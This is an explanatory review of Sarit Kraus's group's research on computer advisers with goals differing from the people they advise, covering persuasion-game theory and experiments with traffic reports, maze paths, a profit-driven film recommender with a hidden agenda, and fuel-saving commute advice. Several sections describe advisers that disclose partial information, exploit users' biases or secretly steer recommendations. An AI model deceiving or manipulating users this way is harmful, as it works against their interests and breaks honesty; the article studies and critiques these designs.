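# Sarit Kraus on agents that give strategic advice to people

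## Advisers with goals of their own

A strategic adviser is a computer program that gives a person advice or information while pursuing a goal that differs from the person's. For example, a driver wants to get to work quickly, but the designer of the navigation system built it to save fuel. The system has traffic data for every road. The fastest road may take the most fuel, so every morning the system can recommend the road that suits the driver, the one that takes the least fuel, or a compromise. The driver chooses the road, and can ignore the recommendation or turn the system off.

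Sarit Kraus, a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, began working on this problem after years of building programs that negotiate with people. Her main co-authors on it are Amos Azaria, who wrote his doctorate at Bar-Ilan on automated persuasion; Ya'akov Gal of Ben-Gurion University; Zinovi Rabinovich; and Claudia Goldman of General Motors' technical centre in Herzliya. In their papers, they call the program, or adviser, the Sender and the person advised the Receiver.

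*Strategic Advice Provision in Repeated Human-Agent Interactions*, by Azaria, Gal and colleagues, gives the navigation example and a medical one. In the medical example, a decision-support system for doctors suggests a more traditional treatment instead of a highly effective new antibiotic, to slow the spread of drug resistance. The system is pursuing a public good to the patient's disadvantage.

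In both examples the two sides want partly the same thing, and the group chose such cases on purpose. In *Automated Agents for Human Persuasion*, an outline of his doctoral work, Azaria reasons that an adviser with exactly the person's goals should simply reveal everything and recommend what is best for both. If the goals are flatly opposed, the adviser will probably reveal nothing and the person will probably ignore it. Strategy matters when the goals partly overlap. In *Strategic information disclosure to people with multiple alternatives*, Azaria, Rabinovich and colleagues (2011) derive the adviser's goal from the utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) that the agent's designer wants to maximise, so a "self-interested" adviser in this work is one that serves whoever built it.

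### Persuasion games

Economists already had a theory of such encounters. In a persuasion game, an informed player tries to influence the action of a less informed one, and the action determines how well both do. In the early model, from Sobel and Crawford's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the informed player divides the range of possible facts into segments and reports only which segment contains the truth. For example, a navigation system that knows a road will take 52 minutes might report only that it will take less than an hour. The more similar the two players' preferences, the more informative the reports can be.

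In Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the sender instead chooses in advance how to gather and report information, and cannot distort or hide the result afterwards. Their example is a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants just verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. With no investigation the judge always acquits, and with a perfectly revealing one she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a less precise investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3 in 7 innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A defendant it incriminates is then guilty with probability one half, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent and understands how and why the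 prosecutor designed the investigation.

Kraus's group adopted this set-up for its work on information disclosure. In *Strategic Information Disclosure to People with Multiple Alternatives* (Azaria, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2013), the adviser commits in advance to a disclosure rule, which gives the probability of sending each message in each state of the world. If the adviser's own view of the world is noisy, the rule gives these probabilities for each thing it might observe instead.

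The theory assumes that both players follow equilibrium strategies, meaning that neither could do better by changing strategy alone. This demands a lot of the judge, who has to update her beliefs by exactly the right amount and then take the best action every time, even when it is only slightly better than another action or tied with it.

### Equilibrium agents against people

Kraus had reason to doubt that people behave like this, because she had already built a program on that assumption. *Resolving crises through automated bilateral negotiations* (Kraus, Hoz-Weiss and colleagues, 2008) describes the program, which could play either side in a simulation of the 1995 fishing dispute between Canada and Spain. The dispute began when a Canadian vessel fired on and captured a Spanish trawler. The players bargained over the total catch, ship subsidies, pollution and trade sanctions, and either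 side could walk out and use military force. The program worked backwards from the deadline to find a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a pair of strategies that remain best responses to each other from every point in the talks onward.

In preliminary trials, the human negotiators grew frustrated with the program, and the talks often ended without agreement. In *Human-Agent Decision-making*, a survey of her group's agents, Kraus (2016) blames the program's inflexibility. The equilibrium agreement did not change over time, so the program never compromised. Because people expect some haggling, the group let the program open with a more ambitious offer than it expected to end with, and accept deals somewhat below its target. They also had it assume that people keep promises even when nothing forces them to.

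The repaired version did well in one role. Across all talks at Bar-Ilan it averaged 808 points as Spain, against 669 for students playing Spain against other students. As Canada it averaged 554 against the students' 595, a difference that was not statistically significant. (Kraus's survey remembers the program as scoring higher in both roles, which the 2008 averages do not bear out.)

Neither paper gives figures for the failed preliminary trials, so the evidence from the fishing dispute is telling but mostly anecdotal. The survey's better evidence comes from "revelation games", in which two players decide whether to disclose private information and then bargain for two rounds. Hundreds of people took part. People outscored the equilibrium agents, and a program that had learned from data how people respond to offers outscored both. The equilibrium agent made very selfish offers in the last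 round, and people rejected most of them. In another game, where agreements were unenforceable, the equilibrium strategy was never to keep them, and the agent usually failed to reach its goal in preliminary experiments. The evidence is weaker for two other scenarios, a tobacco treaty and a job interview, because the group never ran the equilibrium agent against people. It inferred from talks between humans that they would have rejected the agent's offers.

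There were exceptions, which Kraus reports with some surprise. In a "contract game", two service providers compete to strike deals with one customer. An equilibrium agent playing the customer did better than people in that role in the United States, Israel and China. Kraus suspects that competition between the providers led them to accept demands that people reject in other settings. The same kind of agent did worse than people when it played a provider, probably because human customers often failed to reach a goal they already had the resources to reach. Equilibrium methods also did well in security games, where a defender randomises patrols against an attacker who can observe the pattern. In a field experiment on fare evasion in the Los Angeles metro, game-theoretic schedules significantly outperformed random ones, even though officers supplemented the random ones with real-time knowledge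 of the situation. In one persuasion game, about how many sandwiches to prepare for a conference, the equilibrium adviser did about as well as one built on a learned model of people.

Kraus's explanation is that the human in a security or persuasion game makes one choice, whereas a negotiator makes many and so has many chances to depart from the theory. If this hypothesis is right, her bargaining results are an unreliable guide to advice, because a driver who reads one traffic report and picks one road is closer to the cases where equilibrium did tolerably well. Azaria and colleagues raise a separate objection for advice that is repeated day after day. The driver may not know the adviser's costs and benefits, and people's reactions over time are hard to predict, so the standard game-theoretic analysis lacks much of the information it needs.

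### What people do with advice

In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) measured in three studies how much weight people gave to someone else's opinion, and in a fourth how much they would pay for it. People discounted advice relative to their own opinion. They also formed a view of an adviser quickly and revised it unevenly, so an adviser may lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. The second result probably matters more for an adviser that advises the same driver every morning.

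*Seeking advice* describes the discounting of advice as the most consistent finding in research on how people revise their judgements. It notes that discounting usually makes people less accurate, since averaging one's own estimate with another person's tends to beat relying on either alone. Kraus's group also cites the finding, along with a 2006 review of the field by Bonaccio and Dalal. It is less clear whether discounting is a mistake. The chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that participants bring to the laboratory a caution that serves them well outside it, where trusting too much can do serious harm. That caution looks quite reasonable when the adviser does have other goals.

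Kuang, Weber and Dana (2007), in *How effective is advice from interested parties?*, tested the effect of such goals. Two players each chose a, b or c, and earned money only if their choices matched. Each player then got 6 points for a, 5 for b or 4 for c, at 50 cents a point. A third person made no choice but earned 5 points if both players chose b. In one condition, that third person advised the players. In another, an outsider, paid a fixed fee whatever the players chose, advised them to play b. The same advice worked less well when it came from the person who stood to gain.

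This is good evidence that a known motive weakens advice, but the setting is quite different from a navigation system. Both players could see the whole payoff table, so the adviser knew nothing they did not, and the advice could only help them coordinate. A route adviser knows the traffic, and a driver might well follow a self-interested adviser who has information and ignore one who has none. The 2013 disclosure paper from Kraus's group cites the experiment as evidence both that people discount self-interested advice and that they accept advice from a third party with selfish interests.

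### Modelling the person

If people neither play equilibrium strategies nor take advice at face value, an adviser needs some other forecast of what they will do. The group's usual building block is quantal response, a model in which people choose better options more often, but not always. In the form that Azaria and colleagues use for drivers, each road has a remembered cost in minutes, and without advice the probability of choosing a road is

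P(road) = e^(−λ × cost of that road) ÷ the sum of e^(−λ × cost) over all roads

where e is about 2.718 and λ (lambda) is the driver's sensitivity to differences in cost.

If a driver remembers four roads as taking 60, 70, 60 and 70 minutes, and the sensitivity is 0.1, each 60-minute road gets a term of e^(−6), about 0.00248, and each 70-minute road gets e^(−7), about 0.00091. The chance of taking a road is its term divided by the sum of all four, about 0.00678. That gives 36.6% for each 60-minute road and 13.4% for each 70-minute road, and an average remembered time of about 62.7 minutes for the chosen road. At a sensitivity of zero, the driver picks at random, with a 25% chance for each road. At a sensitivity of 1, the driver almost never picks the slower roads. Only the differences between times matter, so 10 and 20 minutes would give the same percentages as 60 and 70. When there is advice,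 the model adds "follow the advice" as another option with its own remembered time, so a driver who got bad advice yesterday is less likely to follow advice today.

A small amount of noise in a person's decisions can badly upset an adviser's plans. After an incriminating result, the judge in the earlier example values convicting and acquitting equally, so under quantal response she convicts only half the time. The investigation designed for a perfectly rational judge then yields about 30% convictions, roughly what the prosecutor would have got by revealing everything. A prosecutor who knew this would incriminate fewer innocent defendants, so that the judge preferred to convict after an incriminating result. If the judge's sensitivity is 10, on a scale where a just verdict is worth 1 and an unjust one 0, the best investigation of the same form incriminates about 26% of the innocent instead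 of 43%, and brings the conviction rate back up to about 44%. The judge's noise therefore leads the prosecutor to choose a more accurate investigation. This need not happen in general, but it shows why the adviser's best policy depends on the model of the person.

The group's studies of traffic reports, maze paths and daily commutes use the same method. The researchers collect choices from paid volunteers, mostly on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, and fit a model of the person to those choices. They then search for the advice that would score best for the adviser if people behaved as the model predicts, and test it on new people, often in a new version of the task. This test matters because a model can fit one group's behavior in one game and fail elsewhere. In *Giving Advice to People in Path Selection Problems*, Azaria, Rabinovich and colleagues designed their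 adviser to work on mazes that were not in its training data.

Kraus's 2016 survey starts from the premise that an agent in a strategic interaction "should act as best it can to realize its preferences". She applies this to NegoChat, a program that negotiates job terms by typed chat. NegoChat reached better deals for itself, in less time, than an earlier program did, and the people who faced it got worse deals than those who faced the earlier one. Since the aim was to maximise the agent's score, Kraus writes, "this should not be seen as a fault", though she allows that future designers may prefer to maximise the welfare of both sides. On this premise, the person's interests matter only because they affect what the person will do. For example, the group's commuting adviser gives some weight to the driver's time because a driver who keeps being sent down slow roads stops following its advice.

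## Persuading a person once: traffic reports, maze paths and film lists

An adviser that meets a person only once has no reputation to protect. Kraus's group built and tested several such advisers. A traffic centre gave drivers information they lacked. A path adviser recommended routes through a maze that people could see in full but could not easily solve in the time allowed, so its only advantage was computing power. A film service changed its recommendations to favour the films it wanted to sell.

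### True but partial traffic reports

Suppose a toll road is clear on 40% of days and jammed on the rest. Compared with using the free road, a driver who takes it gains $5 when it is clear and loses $5 when it is jammed, so it is worth taking only if the chance of a clear road is at least 50%. With no advice, she never takes it. If an adviser always told her whether the road was clear, she would take it on the clear days and gain $2 a day on average.

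The toll company wants more customers than that, so its adviser, like the prosecutor, commits to a less precise disclosure rule. It reports "good" on every clear day and on two thirds of jammed days. Out of 100 days, the driver hears "good" on 80, of which 40 are clear and 40 are jammed. When she hears "good", the road therefore has a 50% chance of being clear, which is just enough to justify taking it. If she takes the toll road whenever she hears "good", she uses it on 80% of days, gaining $200 in total on the clear ones and losing $200 on the jammed ones. She does no better than with no advice, even though the adviser kept to its published rule and she understood it. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that whenever the best rule leaves the person uncertain, it leaves her effectively indifferent between two actions.

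Azaria and colleagues tested advisers of this type on 308 people in 2011, and the journal version covers 713. In the road game, a driver chooses between a free road, a $4 toll road and an $8 toll road. Each road takes 3 minutes if traffic is flowing, 9 if it is heavy and 18 if it is jammed, and all combinations are equally likely. The driver has a meeting in 3 to 15 minutes, but the adviser does not know exactly when. She earns $23, less the toll and $1 for each minute she is late. (The printed formula leaves out the toll, but the reported earnings are too low to make sense without it.) The subjects' bonuses were proportional to these earnings. The adviser earns more when drivers take toll roads that are not jammed.

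The researchers told the subjects what the adviser wanted and checked that they understood the game. With each message, they also showed the subjects the updated probability of every traffic state, so the subjects didn't have to calculate it. If subjects chose badly, it was not because they had misread the message or trusted the adviser too much.

One adviser, the game theory based agent or GTBA, computes the disclosure rule that would give the adviser the highest average payoff if drivers were perfectly rational. It lists every pattern of behaviour a message might produce, such as "drivers in a hurry take the $8 road and everyone else takes the free one". It assigns messages to each pattern and requires that every kind of driver who hears them would do best by following that pattern. It then searches for the best rule that meets these conditions. The problem is linear, so standard methods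 solve it, though the computation grows exponentially with the number of kinds of driver.

In the 2011 version, GTBA earned $2.15 per driver, more than the $0.56 the theory predicted from rational drivers. Drivers paid tolls to avoid traffic even when they had plenty of time, and their choices were almost unrelated to their meeting times.

The group then fitted a model to these choices. In the model, the driver gives each road a score:

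score = (time weight × minutes) + (toll weight × toll) + a weight for flowing, heavy or jammed traffic

and chooses among the roads by quantal response. The traffic weight allows a driver to dislike a jam for its own sake, over and above the minutes it costs her. Azaria and colleagues checked the model by predicting the responses to each message from the responses to all the others. Its mean squared error was 0.065, against 0.89 for perfect rationality and 0.295 for quantal response applied to money alone. The adviser built on this model is called LUQA.

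The comparison used a second game, in which meetings were 12 to 15 minutes away. The adviser earned one point if the driver took the most expensive of the least congested roads, and nothing otherwise. In 2011, 58% of drivers took that road with the fitted adviser and 28% with GTBA. In the journal version, where the adviser's traffic information was unreliable, the figures were 43.1% and 31.9%. Both differences were statistically significant.

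In this second game a driver should hardly ever pay a toll. She can be at most six minutes late, so the $8 road is never worth its toll, and the $4 road is worth its toll only if the free road is probably jammed and the meeting is 12 or 13 minutes away. A driver who ignored every message and always took the free road would have earned $21.50 on average. In the journal version, drivers advised by GTBA earned $21.20 and those advised by LUQA earned $19.00, a significant difference. In the 2011 paper the gap was smaller ($20.42 against $19.94) and not significant, and the group concluded that the fitted adviser had not hurt drivers. The free road was the money-maximising choice after each of the fitted adviser's four messages, but the 2011 paper reports that 64% of drivers took the $8 road after one of them.

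The bonus seems a better measure of how these drivers did than the fitted scores, because they clicked on a road for money and never sat in traffic. They may still have disliked traffic and got what they wanted, since the 2011 drivers did about equally well with either adviser when measured by the fitted scores. Azaria and colleagues write that the loss in earnings "isn't of great concern", because a traffic centre that cares about drivers can add their earnings to its own goal. That is true, but drivers benefit only if their traffic centre does this.

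Recent theory is more encouraging about people who are merely erratic. In *Less Rational, More Transparent*, Feng, Ho and colleagues (2026) study an adviser that wants a yes to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a driver will accept a trip. If people are perfectly rational, the adviser's best policy is to send one common message, like a quality badge, for all sufficiently favourable cases and to reveal the rest exactly. They prove that this form is still best under quantal response, but that the badge should cover fewer cases the noisier the person is. The reason is the same as for the prosecutor who faced a noisy judge. In the toll-road example, if the driver's sensitivity is 1 per dollar, reporting "good" in only a third of jams instead of two thirds raises her use of the toll road from 40% of days to about 51%, and she comes out about 83 cents a day ahead. Even without knowing exactly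 how noisy people are, the adviser can choose a single policy that achieves at least 89.96% of what it could achieve with that knowledge, whereas the policy designed for rational people may achieve only half.

Noise can push an adviser towards honesty, but the drivers in the road game still lost money to the adviser with the better model of them. This is probably because, besides being noisy, they had a consistent aversion to traffic that their earnings did not justify. An adviser can exploit a consistent bias in a way that it cannot exploit random error.

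The group's sandwich game supports this reading. The seller charges $1 a sandwich and sells one to each person who attends the conference. The organiser has a usually accurate estimate of attendance and discloses part of it. In the version used to compare the advisers, the organiser wanted the seller to make too few sandwiches. The fitted adviser averaged 0.728 points and GTBA 0.715, which is no real difference. Azaria and colleagues had expected this because people sell sandwiches to make money, and the fitted weights support their explanation. A wasted sandwich had a weight of 0.103 and a sold one 0.087, close to the equal weights that profit would imply on average. Because there was no bias to find, the fitted model predicted choices no better than quantal response applied to money.

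They advise starting with GTBA, collecting 20 to 25 choices, and building a fitted model only if the results differ clearly from what rational people would produce. Ten subjects were enough to show a difference in the road game, but a hundred were not enough in the sandwich game. The advice seems sensible, though two games are a thin basis for a general rule, and the test would miss a bias that happened to cancel out in the adviser's average payoff.

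### Maze paths

In *Giving Advice to People in Path Selection Problems*, the adviser had no private information. Each subject tried to find the shortest path through one maze on a coloured grid of 80 by 40 squares, with a larger bonus for a shorter path. The adviser tried to minimise the length of the path plus 15 for every change of colour along it. The colour changes stand for things that a route planner might care about and a driver might not, such as pollution or passing a school. Azaria and colleagues told the subjects that the advice aimed to reduce colour changes as well as length, but not how much weight the adviser gave to colour changes. The paper reports 701 subjects, but its counts of 383 women and 298 men add up to 681.

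People responded in three ways. Followers took the recommended path exactly, even when they thought it was poor. Ignorers chose their own path. Modifiers used the recommendation as a starting point and took "cuts", short detours that leave the recommended path and rejoin it later. A cut may save the person a few steps but add several colour changes, which the adviser wants to avoid. The researchers also counted people as modifiers if they took the path unchanged because they thought it was good.

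The group's adviser, called UMPA, forecasts these cuts from how many steps each would save, whether it lets the person carry on in a straight line, and whether it looks as if it leads towards the exit. For this last feature, a step towards the exit counts as plus one and a step away as minus two, because people tend to weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains. Earlier steps count for more than later ones. UMPA then estimates what a recommendation will really cost:

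expected cost = F × C + M × C<sub>M</sub> + I × C<sub>I</sub>

Here F, M and I are the shares of followers, modifiers and ignorers. C is the adviser's cost if the person follows the path exactly, C<sub>M</sub> is the average cost after the modifiers' cuts, and C<sub>I</sub> is the average cost of the paths people choose without advice. In UMPA, the share of followers is fixed, but there are more modifiers and fewer ignorers when the path looks promising from the start.

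An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose 20% of people are followers, and the adviser's cost is 560 when someone ignores the advice. Path A has a cost of 450 if taken exactly, but it starts in the wrong direction, so 40% ignore it and the other 40% modify it, with an average cost of 500. Its expected cost is 90 + 200 + 224 = 514. Path B has one more colour change and a cost of 465, but it heads straight for the exit. Only 20% ignore it, and the 60% who modify it have an average cost of 475, so its expected cost is 93 + 285 + 112 = 490. Path B is therefore the better recommendation, even though its cost is higher if taken exactly. In the experiment, the adviser's cost for the recommended path barely correlated with its cost for the paths people took (0.06), while UMPA's estimate had a correlation of 0.76.

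An adviser that can predict cuts could also exploit them. It might recommend a path with an obviously unnecessary loop so that people cut across it and end up on a route that benefits the adviser. The designers added a rule "to limit the manipulation effect". UMPA may recommend a path only if, from every point on it to the exit, the adviser does not expect to gain from the person's departures. The rule does not require the path to be good for the person, and UMPA can still recommend a longer path to avoid a colour change. Azaria and colleagues do not report results without the rule, so it is hard to know how much it reduced the adviser's gains.

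They trained UMPA on three mazes at a time and tested it on the fourth. The averages over the four mazes, where lower is better for both sides, were:

| Advice | Adviser's cost | Person's cost (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 559.73 | 142.75 |
| Person-first | 559.55 | 130.85 |
| Adviser-first | 501.68 | 144.60 |
| UMPA | 484.95 | 142.33 |

Person-first advice shortened people's paths by about 8% and did nothing for the adviser. Adviser-first advice cut the adviser's cost by about 10%, so a good many people must have followed it at least in part, and it did not lengthen their paths significantly compared with no advice. UMPA beat adviser-first advice on both counts, and both differences were significant. (One sentence in the paper prints 142.33 as the person's cost for both advisers, evidently by mistake.)

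The paper calls UMPA's advice "mutually beneficial" because of this last comparison, in which the adviser saved 13% and the person saved less than half a step compared with no advice. But the person walked about 9% further than with other advice that the same software could have given.

On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated their trust in UMPA's advice at 3.23 and in adviser-first advice at 2.92. They rated the quality of the advice at 3.29 and 3.05, respectively. Both differences were significant. They show that people can tell a selfish recommendation from a slightly less selfish one, or at least that they like the second more. But the paper gives no ratings for person-first advice, so the results don't show whether people trust UMPA as much as they would an adviser on their side.

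### Film lists

The drivers and the maze solvers knew that the adviser had goals of its own. In 2013 the group tried an adviser whose users did not know this. *Movie Recommender System for Profit Maximization*, by Azaria, Hassidim and colleagues, describes PUMA, an algorithm that takes the ranked list from an existing film recommender and picks different films from it. The study had 215 subjects, again on Mechanical Turk. Each chose 12 favourites from 120 popular films, received 10 recommendations from a catalogue of 16,327, and said whether they would watch each one.

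In the "hidden agenda" experiment, every film had a promotion value between 0.1 and 1, which users never saw. The business earned that value if the user wanted to watch the film. PUMA first needs to know how quickly people lose interest as it moves down the original ranking, and the answer was very slowly:

chance of a yes = 0.6965 − 0.0017 × rank

Users say yes to their best match about 69% of the time and to the film ranked 91st about 54% of the time. PUMA multiplies each film's chance of a yes by its promotion value and recommends the ten films with the highest products. A film ranked 91st with a promotion value of 1 scores 0.54, so it ranks above a best match with a promotion value of 0.7, which scores 0.49.

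The business's average gain rose by 57%, from 0.436 to 0.684 per recommended film. Users wanted to watch 69.8% of PUMA's films, compared with 76.8% of the original recommender's. The business could earn at most 1 per film watched, so nearly all the films on PUMA's lists must have had promotion values close to the maximum.

In the "revenue" experiment, the researchers showed users a random price for each film, from $0.99 to $8.99, and asked whether they would pay it. Few people said yes to the expensive films. By the fitted formula, a film ranked sixth brings in an expected $1.61 at $4.99, against $1.25 at $8.99 and $0.81 at $0.99. PUMA mostly chose films in the middle of the price range, and the average price hardly changed. Revenue per recommended film rose significantly, from $1.33 to $1.71. However, the sales were hypothetical and the subjects received the same small fee whatever they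 answered, so some may have agreed to prices they would not actually pay.

The paper's most striking claim is that altering the lists barely reduced users' satisfaction. Their average rating of the whole list, out of 5, fell from 4.13 to 3.83 in the hidden agenda experiment and from 4.13 to 4.04 in the revenue experiment, and neither drop was significant. But the 215 subjects were split into seven groups of about 30, and a study that small can easily miss a real drop of 0.3. In the maze experiment, which had far more people, a gap of 0.24 in the ratings of advice was significant. The users also had no reason to suspect the list they were rating. Azaria and colleagues, whose lesson for the public is "users beware", concede that people might be irritated to learn that someone had edited their recommendations, but suggest that this is less of a concern because most businesses keep their methods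 secret. Secrecy makes users less likely to find out, but they might still mind if they did.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested what happens when users do find out. They had 2,012 regular readers choose an eBook to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot, and secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When sponsored books were near the top of the search results, 22.4% of people chose one, hardly more than chance. The figure was 26.8% when the chatbot merely showed sponsored books first, and 61.2% when the researchers instructed it to persuade. Warning people in advance and labelling the sponsored books lowered this only to 55.5%, not a significant reduction. Similarly, drivers in the road game who knew exactly what the adviser wanted still paid tolls that could not benefit them.

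The small effect of placement can be reconciled with the film study, where PUMA also made no arguments for its films. Salvi and colleagues left people plenty of unsponsored books to choose from, but PUMA's users saw only the ten films it had picked and answered yes or no to each.

After the book experiment, people could keep their book or swap it for $1. People the chatbot had tried to persuade kept theirs about as often as everyone else. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and by 1.2 in the search group. Most people still kept their book, but a business that wants customers to come back may care about those who gave theirs up because of the sponsorship. Azaria and colleagues expected PUMA to keep its advantage over repeated encounters with the same user,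 because satisfaction had barely fallen, but they did not test this.

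## Advising the same person every day: commuting routes and car climate control

The group had tested repeated advice on commuters a year before the film study. Azaria and colleagues expected an adviser that considered only its own costs to do badly in the long run, because people would learn to ignore it. They wanted one that would accept some extra fuel use in the short term so that the driver would keep listening to it.

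They call such a series of encounters a choice selection process. In each round, the adviser observes the state of the world, such as the traffic on every road that morning, and recommends an action. The person, who can't see the state, then chooses an action and is free to ignore the recommendation. The choice and the state together determine a cost for each side. Another round follows with a fixed probability, which was 0.96 in the experiments. That gives 25 rounds on average, or about a month of commuting.

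In the main commuting game, the driver had four roads to choose from. Conditions changed daily around these averages:

| Road | Minutes | Litres of fuel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 84 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 52 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 64 | 6.0 |

The fastest road used twice as much fuel as the most economical one. Drivers earned a larger bonus for a shorter average trip, while the adviser tried to save fuel. The drivers knew that the adviser's goal differed from theirs, and they could review past advice, choices and travel times. But each day they learned only the travel time on the road they had chosen.

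### The model of the driver

The group modelled the driver as a gambler in front of five slot machines, one for each road and one for "follow the advice". Each option has a remembered cost, which adds up its costs on all past days and gives recent days more weight:

remembered cost = sum over past days of [cost that day ÷ (δ × number of days ago)]

δ is a constant fitted to the data. If δ is 1, a trip that took an hour longer than usual adds 60 minutes to the total the next day, 30 the day after, 20 on the third day and 10 on the sixth. The memory fades quickly at first and then more slowly. Economists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting and usually apply it to future rewards, but *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* notes that people discount past rewards in the same way.

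For each day the driver did not use an option, the model fills in a default value, which the 2012 paper sets at the average travel time on the slowest road. A driver who ignores the advice and has a tolerable trip is therefore more likely to ignore it again.

The group fitted this model to 2,250 choices by 90 people. Its error score was 169.4, where lower is better, against 172.2 for a model in which memories fade at a constant rate, 178.5 for one that weights all past trips equally, and 186.9 for one that covers only the last seven days. Its lead over the constant-rate model is small, so the data are stronger evidence that recent trips count more than they are for the exact curve.

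The remembered costs then go into the quantal response formula. The recommended road gets two terms, one for its own record and one for the record of the advice:

P(recommended road) = [e^(−λ × cost of that road) + e^(−λ × cost of advice)] ÷ [e^(−λ × cost of advice) + the sum of e^(−λ × cost) over all roads]

Suppose again that a driver remembers the four roads as taking 60, 70, 60 and 70 minutes, and that her sensitivity λ is 0.1. (The model adds up past costs, so a remembered cost is a score, but minutes are easier to follow.) Without advice, she takes a given 70-minute road 13% of the time. If the adviser recommends that road and she remembers following advice as taking 60 minutes, the chance rises to 37%. If bad advice has raised that remembered time to 80 minutes, the chance is only 18%, so the recommendation adds 4 percentage points instead of 23. A recommendation can't lower the chance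 in this model, because a driver never avoids a road just because the adviser recommended it.

A driver can learn from bad advice only if she sees how it turned out. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with AI advisers that argued for right or wrong answers. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on an always-right adviser 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the always-wrong adviser persuaded them 48% of the time, and the always-right one 38%. The commuters got only partial feedback. They saw their own travel time but not the times on the other roads, so a driver sent down a 55-minute road could not tell that another took 50 minutes.

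### SAP and its weight

In principle, the adviser could work out the best advice by treating the problem as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe decisions that affect later ones. It would choose the recommendation that minimises expected fuel use today and on all later days, assuming that it also gives the best advice on those days. But the driver's response depends on everything that has happened so far, and there are too many possible histories to work through. Even if travel times are left out, a day can go 16 ways (four recommendations times four choices), so 25 days can go about 10^30 ways. Travel times and fuel use also vary continuously, which rules out the usual approximation methods.

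The group built an approximate planner that simulates many possible futures and picks the best recommendation for today. To keep the computation manageable, it assumes that all later recommendations will be random. This probably makes it undervalue the driver's trust, because trust is less useful when later recommendations are random.

Their other adviser, the Social agent for Advice Provision (SAP), doesn't plan at all. Each morning it recommends the road with the lowest value of

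(1 − w) × (minutes ÷ average minutes) + w × (litres ÷ average litres)

where w is its selfishness, from 0 to 1. At 0, SAP gives person-first advice, and at 1, adviser-first advice. Dividing by the averages, which for these roads are 68 minutes and 5.6 litres, puts time and fuel on the same scale.

To find w, the researchers simulated 10,000 drivers for each value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and kept the value with the lowest average fuel use. With the driver model described above, the best value was 0.58. They also simulated a stricter driver, who takes the option with the best record except for an occasional random choice. The best value was then 0.29, presumably because such a driver drops the advice as soon as some road has a better record.

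The weight sets how much extra driving time SAP will accept to save fuel. At 0.58, it will recommend a road that takes up to about 17 minutes longer for each litre saved. At 0.29, the limit is about 5 minutes. If every road were exactly average one morning, SAP would recommend road 1, at 72 minutes, with the 0.58 weight and would narrowly favour road 3, at 52 minutes, with the 0.29 weight.

### Results with commuters

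The averages per trip were:

| Advice | Fuel (litres) | Time (minutes) | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 6.20 | 64 | – |
| Person-first | 6.44 | 56.6 | 63.6% |
| Adviser-first | 5.88 | 64.32 | 31.0% |
| SAP, w = 0.29 | 5.76 | 56.6 | 70.8% |
| Monte Carlo planner | 5.35 | 67.1 | 52.2% |
| SAP, w = 0.58 | 5.08 | 64.8 | 52.6% |

Azaria and colleagues report 375 subjects in the 2012 paper and 123 in the journal version, though the figures for every group that appears in both are identical. The 2012 total includes further tests on other roads that the journal version leaves out, which may explain the gap.

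Adviser-first advice did poorly, much as the group had expected. People followed it 31% of the time, compared with 25% if they had chosen roads at random, and it saved only 5% of the fuel. The more selfish SAP saved 18% of the fuel compared with no advice, significantly more than any other adviser. With it, drivers took less than a minute longer than with no advice, but over 8 minutes longer than with person-first advice.

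The less selfish SAP is the more interesting result for readers who care about both sides, because its drivers were as quick as those who got person-first advice and still used 7% less fuel than drivers with no advice. The more selfish version saved the adviser another 0.68 litres a trip but made the trip 8.2 minutes longer. The two versions differed only in the model of the driver used to set the weight. As in the toll-road game, the better model of people improved the adviser's results and made the people's worse.

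Azaria and colleagues anticipate this complaint. They reply that SAP's only goal was to save fuel, and that they chose a "more confrontational setting" to show what the method could do. They argue that the simulations would favour a lower weight if the adviser expected a longer relationship. That is plausible, but they did not run the experiment with a longer horizon.

The researchers were surprised that people followed the less selfish SAP more often than person-first advice, and suggested that advice that always suits the driver may seem too good to be true. Other studies provide some evidence for such an effect. *Too good to be true* (2024) reports that people reject free gifts from robots because they infer bad intentions. In *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents* (2025), Lebrun, Bartneck and colleagues asked 855 people to imagine a human or robot seller offering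 them a car at a 5% or 85% discount. The larger discount made people more suspicious but also more willing to buy, so suspicion does not necessarily lower acceptance. People also suspected the robot less than the human. It is also unclear how the commuters would have noticed that the advice was too good, since they never saw the times on the other roads.

The 2012 paper also tests both versions of SAP on new people and new roads, with new weights found in the same way. Time and fuel were independent in one set of roads and linked by a transport engineering model in the other.

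| Roads | w | Fuel (litres) | Time (minutes) | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.33 | 4.048 | 49.98 | 67.0% |
| Independent | 0.66 | 3.858 | 55.48 | 41.9% |
| Linked | 0.26 | 7.423 | 70.96 | 63.0% |
| Linked | 0.68 | 7.236 | 73.58 | 37.3% |

The more selfish version won again, but by only 5% on the independent roads and 3% on the linked ones, compared with 12% in the main experiment. The ranking of the two versions therefore carries over to these roads, but the paper gives no results for them without advice, so it is unclear how much fuel either version saved.

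### Two mornings with one driver

Both papers describe a driver for whom one road would have taken 43 minutes and used 3 litres of fuel. SAP recommended a road that took 18 minutes and used 4.19 litres, the most of any road that day, and the driver accepted. The next day SAP recommended a road that took 31 minutes and used 1.6 litres, and the driver accepted again.

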